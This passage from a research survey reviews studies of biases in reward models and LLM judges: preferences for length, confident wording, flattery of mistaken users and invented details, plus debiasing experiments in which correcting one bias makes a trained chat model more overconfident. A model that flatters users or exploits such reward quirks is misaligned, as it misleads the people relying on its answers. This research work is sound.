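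Averaging doesn't remove side effects that occur in every edit. If the original reply has a typo and the rewriting model also corrects it, the effect of the correction looks like an effect of confidence. Even edits that shouldn't matter can change the result. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences frequently reverse after edits that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases. To reduce side effects, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrite twice. A language model first adds the attribute, then rewrites the result to remove it. They compare these two versions with each other and not with the original, so the side effects of rewriting largely cancel. Wang and colleagues use rewriting models from three companies, reasoning that an effect common to all three probably comes from the attribute.

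### Five models and five suspected biases

Length was the first of these biases to attract much study. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues showed in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that response length correlates with the labels in preference datasets. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) whether this and other known problems persist in five reward models. These were an older DeBERTa-based model from the OpenAssistant project and four newer models, three from Skywork's V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI.

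To test the effect of length, they used school mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be made longer without becoming wrong. Each reward model compared an incorrect solution with a correct one of similar length (about 170 to 180 words), then with a padded version of the correct one (about 480 words). To test the effect of confidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and measured how much less often the reward models preferred it to an incorrect one. To test for flattery, they edited the prompt instead of the response, adding a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They counted only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion.

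| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins | Accuracy lost if the correct answer hedges | Sides with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% |

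The DeBERTa model has the well-known bias toward longer answers. It doesn't reliably score correct answers above incorrect ones of equal length, but it scores the correct answer higher 84% of the time when that answer is much longer. The newer models favor shorter ones, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that the developers curated against verbosity. Padding may also have made some solutions worse, since a small language model wrote the padded versions.

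The same newer models still tend to give longer responses higher scores on RewardBench 2, with correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47. Longer responses there may be better, or the models may treat length differently outside mathematics. The correlations can't distinguish these explanations, so they don't establish that the models reward length itself.

The hedging penalty is too large to be a side effect of length. The hedge adds only seven words, while the newer models lost between 8 and 25 points with about 300 words of padding. But these models can't check most answers, so it could be reasonable for them to treat doubt as a sign of error. Comparing two *incorrect* answers is therefore more informative. On the mathematics questions, the four newer models preferred the hedged wrong answer to the direct wrong answer in less than 6% of cases.

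The DeBERTa model's 63% in the last column is weak evidence of flattery. When the user suggested the *right* answer, the model chose it only 60% of the time, although it had answered all of these questions correctly before. Any added sentence seems to disturb its choices. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the right answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it, so its 58% is much more likely to reflect flattery.

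Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models' accuracy depended on the correct answer's position in a list of options. On the multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 28 percentage points for the DeBERTa model and 8 to 17 for the newer models. Scores also correlated with how typical a response was of a particular language model's writing. These correlations averaged only about 0.1, but they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude for some language models. This test involved no edits, so a language model whose style scores well may just write better answers.

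### Which biases a simple correction removes

Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the response as a vector h. To find a direction for verbosity, Fein and colleagues average the vectors of padded answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length one. Calling this direction p, the correction is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With α = 1, it deletes everything in h that lies along p. The reward model then computes its score as usual.

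The correction cut the average penalty for hedging from 23 points to almost nothing, and it pushed accuracy more than two points the other way only on the DeBERTa model. For length, the correction raised the share of cases where AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the padded correct answer from 56% to 76%, but Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only two points. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point under any of these corrections.

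Fein and colleagues also classify answer order as correctable, which seems generous. The correction reduced the DeBERTa model's variation on mathematics from 28 points to 4, but reduced Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's only from 17 to 16.

Sycophancy was harder to correct. On one set of reasoning tasks, the correction cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong users from 37% to 16%, but it also cut agreement with right users, on questions the model had first got wrong, from 57% to 17%. A direction for "agrees with the user" doesn't separate these cases, which differ in whether the user is correct. Fein and colleagues expect writing style to be hard to correct too, because it is entangled with content.

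### Comparing a model with its training data

Unlike Fein and colleagues, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined the training data of the reward models they studied, four models trained on one Skywork collection. They looked at five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute, they built 100 edited pairs and had three people judge every pair.

When only one response in a training pair was structured, that response won 65.5% of the time; the figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the reward models favoured lists about as often as people did, but for jargon and vagueness they disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time.

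The average correlation between an attribute and being preferred, across the five attributes, was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that training magnifies small imbalances in the data. But both figures come from the edited pairs, which newly recruited people judged. The gap shows that the models differ from these judges, who may also differ from whoever labelled the training data. The two groups apparently differed on jargon, which correlated more positively with the training labels than with the new judgements. The researchers suggest that an attribute is easier to notice when an edit isolates it.

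How often a reward model prefers the edited version is also a poor measure of magnification. Suppose jargon wins 54.4% of the training pairs that differ in it, and nothing else about those pairs matters. A reward model that fits this perfectly scores jargon higher by ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points. In edited pairs where jargon is the only difference, the version with jargon then always scores higher, so the model's preference rate is 100% even though it hasn't exaggerated anything. The average score difference would show that the preference is slight, which is a good reason to report bias strength as Wang and colleagues do.

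For sycophancy, the reward models and people favoured the flattering version at similar rates, but often on different questions. They disagreed on about 41% of individual pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random. General-purpose language models acting as judges were much more sycophantic, choosing the flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. This is a concern for any method that relies on an LLM judge to identify undesirable preferences.

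### Finding biases nobody listed

All of these tests start from a list, so they can only find what is on it, as with a fixed list of traits for a dataset. Wang and colleagues apply propose-and-check to the reward model itself. A language model reads sampled responses with their scores and suggests attributes that seem to raise the score. The method measures each attribute's effect by editing responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the two versions. It keeps attributes that raise the reward model's score but make the response worse according to the judge, asks for variations on them, and repeats.

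They ran this on Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, using synthetic prompts on 20 topics. Seven of those topics yielded a total of 17 candidate biases. In a final test on new prompts, ten of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest of the ten is a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by accident. A typo in one sampled response led to the suggestion "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". The reward model gave lower scores to typos and to the next variation, doubled words, but higher scores to the one after that, extra spacing. A procedure that proposed attributes only once would probably have missed this preference, and a dataset description could have revealed it only if the dataset contained such text.

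A more important bias appeared in questions about made-up events, where the reward model favoured answers with an uncited quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues then wrote a broader attribute by hand, the presence of specific invented details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward model's score by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time. This directly measures the reward model's preference for answers that are confident but false, a combination that dataset methods handle poorly.

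However, "bias" here means a disagreement with one judge. The confirmed list also includes behaviours that many people would want a reward model to favour, such as suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory and giving steps for reporting unethical behaviour to a platform or the police. The effect of an attribute can also depend on the prompt. Lists made no difference to the score across a broad mix of prompts but raised it by 2.3 points for how-to questions.

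The search also depends on what the sampled responses contain. When Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model, the proposer found them most often when a fair share of the samples had the relevant attribute and a fair share did not. An attribute missing from every sample can appear only through later variations.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose behaviours that could explain why a reward model scored one response higher than another, given the prompt and both responses. Two edits test each proposal. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. The language model is then trained with DPO, using proposals that pass both tests as "chosen" examples and the rest as "rejected" ones.

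On one reward model, 36% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 48% for the best trained explainer. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, 25% would pass. In 92% of cases, the best explainer's suggestions correctly predicted which response the reward model had preferred. Some suggestions may fail the edits only because the rewriting was clumsy, but the gap between 92% and 48% suggests that an explanation can reliably predict the preferred response without identifying what changes the score. Descriptions of datasets may have the same problem, since researchers mostly judge them by prediction.

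From 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues distilled six behaviours that may raise scores without improving the answer:

- padding the answer with repetition
- using polished or prestigious language
- restating the user's own context
- broadening the scope beyond the question
- using more assertive wording
- adding precise-looking uncertainty

The last two rewarded behaviours, assertive wording and uncertainty, seem to conflict. The paper illustrates assertive wording by changing "you can expect around 70% accuracy" to "you should expect", and uncertainty by adding "with roughly 80–90% confidence" to the same sentence. A numerical caveat can sound expert, whereas "I'm not sure" sounds ignorant, so a single scale from hedged to confident would put these two behaviours at opposite ends even though both are rewarded.

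*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) looks for biases in LLM judges. A larger language model rewrites the worse response in each pair to exploit a known bias. If the judge prefers the rewritten response, it has to explain its choice, and the larger model checks the explanation for other possible biases. The method tests each new candidate by editing the worse responses in a separate test set with objectively correct answers to exploit it, and keeps the candidate if the judge makes more mistakes than before.

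This produced between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven judges, but the counts are probably too high. The rule accepts any increase in errors, however small, so about half of the candidates that have no effect would pass by chance.

Length is a bigger problem. In a check on two judges, the rewritten responses were about 30% longer than the originals. Lai and colleagues cut them back to roughly the original length and measured the error rates again:

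| Judge | Original responses | With added biases | With added biases, cut to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.9% | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 34.7% | 54.7% | 36.1% |

They conclude that length isn't the main cause, because some increase remains. But only 3.0 of the 21.5 added points remain for Llama, and 1.4 of 20.0 for Mistral. Cutting a response short may also remove the passage that contained the bias, so the part of the increase not due to length lies somewhere between these figures and the full increase, and we can't tell where from this experiment.

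### Looking inside the model

Editing responses shows how a reward model's score changes, but not what happens inside the model. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, looked inside a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's internal activations at six layers, with about 32,000 features each, whereas WIMHF uses embeddings of the responses. They could then delete a feature from the model's computation and see how the score changed, without rewriting any text.

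Testing every feature this way would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect of all 32,000 features in a layer with a quick linear approximation and individually deleted only the 300 most promising ones. They also searched only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, and may have missed features that matter in ordinary pairs.

One feature responded to "I don't know". Deleting that feature raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Several features responded to parts of web addresses and lowered the score. Others raised the score when the assistant said "You're right" and admitted to being wrong. To confirm this, the researchers added the same kind of admission to plain factual answers, such as "Paris is the capital of France". The score rose even though the user hadn't corrected anything. Deleting the features reversed only part of the increase, so other parts of the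 model must also contribute.

A commenter on the post checked the first two features against the training data by counting strings. In pairs where only one response contained "I don't know", that response won 165 times and lost 230 times, a win rate of 42%. In the same dataset, WIMHF's estimate for expressing uncertainty or deflecting is 14 points lower at equal length, which implies a win rate of about 43%. The match is reassuring because counting strings is very different from training an autoencoder, though the two attributes overlap only in part.

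For web addresses the imbalance was far larger, with 940 losses and 199 wins. The reward model's penalty for links thus reflects its data, but crudely. The model scores a fabricated address below an irrelevant fact about Paris, which is a poor way to judge a source's quality. Another commenter asked whether reading high-scoring responses and editing them would have revealed the same patterns. Riggs replied that features help to generate hypotheses and show whether an edit has changed something unintended, but the post doesn't test the two approaches against each other.

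Later work focuses on particular uses. *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looks for features behind a reward model's safety decisions. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder with assigned meanings for certain features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. It uses natural differences between responses to train each feature to track its attribute, and edited responses to fix the feature's direction. Assigning meanings in advance makes the features' names reliable but gives up the chance to discover an attribute nobody had in mind.

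Liu and colleagues then adjust the weights w that turn h into a score. If the score is a weighted sum, this is closely related to the correction by Fein and colleagues, because

$$w^\top\big(h - (p^\top h)\,p\big) = \big(w - (w^\top p)\,p\big)^\top h$$

Deleting a direction from the response's vector has the same effect as deleting it from the weights. Liu and colleagues report that chat models trained with the adjusted scores gave less sycophantic responses, as rated by a language model. This seems to contradict Fein and colleagues' finding that sycophancy resists linear correction, but their test was harder, because the reward model had to stop siding with users who were wrong and still side with those who were right.

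### Agreement and disagreement with dataset descriptions

The evidence from preference data and the evidence from edited responses agree best on confidence. WIMHF finds a dislike of hedging in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and reward models trained on quite different data also penalise it. Editing the responses shows that the penalty applies even when the direct answer is wrong.

Annotators in Arena, MultiPref and PRISM tend to choose the more verbose response, but the newer reward models give padded responses lower scores in mathematics. Descriptions of public datasets therefore may not predict whether a current reward model rewards or penalizes length.

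Editing the prompt is useful for testing flattery. WIMHF produced no feature for agreement with the user, and the agreement trait in Feedback Forensics applies to at most 5% of pairs, but Fein and colleagues could create as many cases of a mistaken user as they wanted. Edited tests don't depend on how common a situation was in the training data, so they also don't measure how often the bias will matter in use.

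A reward model can have a bias that its preference data lack. It begins as a language model and keeps much of what that model learned. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and found that their values differ with the language model they started from. The three Skywork models tested by Fein and colleagues started from different language models but went through the same training pipeline, and they sided with mistaken users 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. One is much smaller than the other two, so size may explain part of that range. A bias may also concern text unlike anything in the preference data. Triple spacing is probably an example, which would mean that no annotator ever judged it.

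A reward model can also lack preferences that were present in its source datasets. Opposite preferences can cancel out when developers pool datasets, and filtering the pool can remove others. A small model may also fail to learn a preference that depends on context and learn a rough substitute instead. Riggs thinks this happened with the links because the labels were inconsistent and the model's ability was limited. Annotators may have been rejecting useless or invented sources, and the model, unable to recognise those, may have learned to penalise "https" instead.

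## Relabelling data and retraining models

If a description identifies something that models learn from a dataset, then changing the pairs it applies to and retraining should change a model's behaviour in a predictable way. This is a more demanding test than predicting held-out choices, because a trait can predict choices just by being correlated with them. Retraining shows whether particular pairs affect what a model learns.

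### Flipping 1,000 labels in Chatbot Arena

Movva and colleagues ran this test on WIMHF's refusal feature for Chatbot Arena, where voters tended to reject responses that refused a request. They took the pairs with the largest values of the feature, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and trained a small reward model on the altered data. They measured its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random guessing is right 25% of the time.

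Trained on the original votes, the reward model answered 8.9% of safety questions correctly. A score so far below chance means it had learned to favour unsafe responses. Accuracy rose as the researchers flipped more pairs, reaching 46.2% with 1,000 flipped, so the model still got more than half of the questions wrong. Scores for other skills, such as mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error. The paper's abstract gives the safety gain as "+37%", which is in percentage points. In relative terms, accuracy rose about fivefold.

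Movva and colleagues don't report a control in which they flipped 1,000 other pairs. Flipping random pairs would mostly weaken what the model had learned, which might raise its accuracy towards 25% but is very unlikely to raise it to 46%. A more useful control would select pairs without the autoencoder, for example by searching for phrases like "I can't assist with that" or by using Min and colleagues' influence estimates, which are calculated from a set of trusted safety pairs. If a simple search worked equally well, WIMHF would still be useful for revealing the problem, but it wouldn't be necessary for fixing the data.

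The experiment shows that the feature locates pairs that matter for safety. It doesn't test the feature's name, because the researchers selected pairs by the feature's numerical values. "Refuses user's request" may describe those 1,000 pairs less well than "declines to write sexual or violent fiction". The researchers could compare the two descriptions by having an LLM judge select pairs using each one alone, then flipping the preference labels in each selection and retraining.

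Flipping the 1,000 labels also adds 1,000 judgements that no voter made, whereas deleting the pairs would show what the model learns without those votes. Some of the new judgements are debatable. In one of the four pairs printed in the paper, the user requested an interview with a plane crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. One model wrote it as dark comedy and the other refused, and the flipped label marks the refusal as the better response. A reward model trained on such labels might start to favour refusals of harmless requests too, which scores for mathematics wouldn't reveal.

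Movva and colleagues didn't train a chat model with the corrected reward model, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is unknown.

### Leaderboard ratings and personal preferences

The same 1,000 flips change Arena's ratings, which use the Elo system from chess. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points, enough to turn an even match into a 57% chance of winning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer, higher-rated models tended to lose more, which suggests they refuse less often.

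These shifts show how much a ranking can depend on one kind of vote. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the correct one, since it replaces visitors' judgements with the researchers' own. Which ranking is better depends on whether the leaderboard should measure what visitors like or whether models behave as they should.

Features can also help to personalise predictions. Giving each Community Alignment annotator a separate coefficient for prose versus lists raised AUC by 1.1%. When only a few of an annotator's conversations were available, picking those in which the responses differed most in formatting helped more than picking at random. The researchers chose formatting because personalising it is low-risk, whereas tailoring political content could create echo chambers.

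Neither experiment required the feature's name to be accurate. Wojtowicz and colleagues came closer to testing the accuracy of descriptions in their experiments on moral dilemmas and films. After each choice, participants saw a plain-language description of what the preference model had inferred about them and could correct it. Using these corrections to guide the model's estimate of each person's preferences further improved its predictions of held-out choices. If the descriptions hadn't matched the numerical directions they named, the corrections would probably have made the predictions worse. The result may not carry over to descriptions of chatbot responses.

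### Which features training strengthens

Another approach is to track which features a model relies on as it learns from preference data. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, kept two Gemma 2 chat models frozen and trained a small adapter that could only strengthen or weaken features of a sparse autoencoder at one layer. They trained the adapter on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a method related to DPO, so its adjustments show which features help the model fit the preference labels.

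A language model sorted the features into groups by their descriptions. "Style" covered features such as list formatting and punctuation, and "alignment" covered concepts such as honesty, safety and ethics. The table shows how the adapter changed each group's share of the active features and how the training loss changed when the researchers disabled the adapter's control over one group. A lower loss means a better fit to the preference labels.

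| | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Style features, share before and after | 19% → 50% | 12% → 42% |
| Alignment features, share before and after | 23% → 13% | 19% → 9% |
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss with alignment features disabled | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss with style features disabled | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss after retraining without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Per feature, disabling style features raised the loss about 37 times as much as disabling alignment features in the 2B model, and about 6 times as much in the 9B model. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the training rewards presentation as a substitute for quality. When they trained new adapters without access to style features, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 56.1 to 60.1 for the 2B model but only from 62.1 to 62.8 for the 9B model.

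However, these adapters are a poor substitute for ordinary training. The full adapter reduced the 9B model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 35% to 0.2%, and its score on school mathematics from 76% to zero. Removing style features raised these only to 6% and 19%. Conventional SimPO training of the whole 2B model gave a TruthfulQA score of 61.4, higher than the adapter without style features, so learning style need not reduce truthfulness. The sorting of features was also imprecise, with a correlation of 0.45 to 0.76 with human labels. A language model labelled UltraFeedback, so the result concerns machine feedback more than human feedback.

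The last row of the table is relevant to removing a bias. Disabling style features in the trained 9B adapter raised the loss by 0.75, but a new adapter trained without them ended with a loss only 0.16 above the original's, because it learned to use other features that fit the labels almost as well.

### Training against a described bias

He and colleagues corrected reward models using the behaviours that RewardExplainer discovered. They kept the preferred response in each training pair and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected one to add a behaviour such as padding or assertive wording. After removing pairs in which the preferred response was no longer better, they fine-tuned the reward model on the rest so that it would learn not to reward the behaviour.

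As a control, they fine-tuned each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks mislead a reward model, and on the benchmark's sycophancy questions.

| Reward model and test | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, overall | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral, overall | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
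| Skywork, overall | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| FsfairX, sycophancy | 68.6% | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| RM-Mistral, sycophancy | 77.6% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Skywork, sycophancy | 79.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% |

Ordinary data alone produced 60 to 71% of the overall gain, so the descriptions can account for at most the remaining 29 to 40%. On a second bias benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, ordinary data produced only about a third of the gain for FsfairX and about a fifth for RM-Mistral, so the targeted data had a clearer advantage for these two models. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of general judging ability, rose or fell by less than two points.

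The control doesn't separate the effect of the descriptions from the effect of the rewriting. GPT-4o rewrote every rejected response in the targeted data, and training against rewritten responses might help regardless of which behaviour they contain. A better comparison would have used rewrites that added behaviours that had failed RewardExplainer's own tests.

Training on ordinary data made all three reward models worse on sycophancy, even though their overall scores improved. The targeted data prevented this for two of them, but Skywork still ended 2.4 points below where it started. That drop is small (five questions, if the category has 210 as the published percentages suggest), but it shows that an overall improvement doesn't establish that every bias has shrunk.

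### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied this problem by training a chat model. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on Llama-3.2-3B with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tokens}}(y)}{100}$$

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
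|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

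One likely reason is that hedges make responses longer. At λ = 8, cutting a ten-token hedge gains 0.8 points, and this reward model already gives hedged answers lower scores. Accuracy may have fallen for a separate reason, since a shorter response leaves less room to work out an answer. The experiment covers only one small chat model and one reward model, so it shows that substitution happens but not how common it is.

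Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the responses of chat models trained with and without them. They ask whether true quality changed and whether another unwanted feature changed as well:

| True quality | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Declines | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

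They prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the test includes perfect quality ratings. The reason is that the result of training also depends on the chat model at the start. In theory, training with a reward R leads to

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

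where π_ref is the starting model and β sets how strongly training holds the new model to it. Suppose a length penalty makes every short answer ten times as likely relative to a long one. One chat model starts with 80% long hedged answers, 16% short hedged ones and 4% short confident ones. Training raises its share of confident answers from 4% to 14%. If another model starts with the two kinds of short answer in the opposite proportions, its share rises from 16% to 57%. The reward model and its benchmark scores are the same in both cases.

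The proof constructs cases where this happens and doesn't estimate how common they are in practice. But Movva and colleagues tested the flipped labels on a fixed set of this kind, RewardBench 2, and He and colleagues' benchmarks are also fixed sets. A rise from 8.9% to 46.2% can't show that a chat model trained with the corrected reward model would be safer or wouldn't acquire another fault.

Published corrections can improve a test score without removing the bias it is meant to measure. Lamparth and colleagues applied a correction meant to remove the effect of length to five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval responses, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in magnitude. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer models then tended to score shorter answers higher, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. When the reward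 models were used to choose the best of several answers to mathematics questions, the correction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one of them.

The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none had enough evidence to confirm a success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others report that the resulting chat model gave better responses, but do not report whether other biases changed.

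### Acting on a single description

Suppose a developer adds a length penalty because a description method indicates that annotators prefer longer responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the correction with at least two different chat models, either by briefly training them or by having the reward model choose among several of their responses. They advise tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. A length penalty could favour sycophancy. Among 14,375 responses to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. However, the GRPO experiment found no significant change in sycophancy.

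Another approach keeps the whole mix of preferences stable instead of correcting one preference at a time. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that models trained repeatedly on preferences between their own responses drift towards the most common preferences. They had GPT-4o infer which of 25 listed features explained each original choice, then instructed the model so that each feature stayed as common in later rounds as in the original data. This also reduced the growth in response length, which they hadn't targeted. But the method preserves unwanted preferences along with useful ones, and it depends on GPT-4o's unverified explanations and a fixed list of features.

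Tracking a fixed list of biases can rule out substitution only by biases on the list. Automatic description could help find others. A developer could pair responses from chat models trained with and without the correction, then run VibeCheck or the first two steps of WIMHF on the pairs. Neither method needs human labels to find differences, so either could reveal a new habit that nobody had thought to measure.
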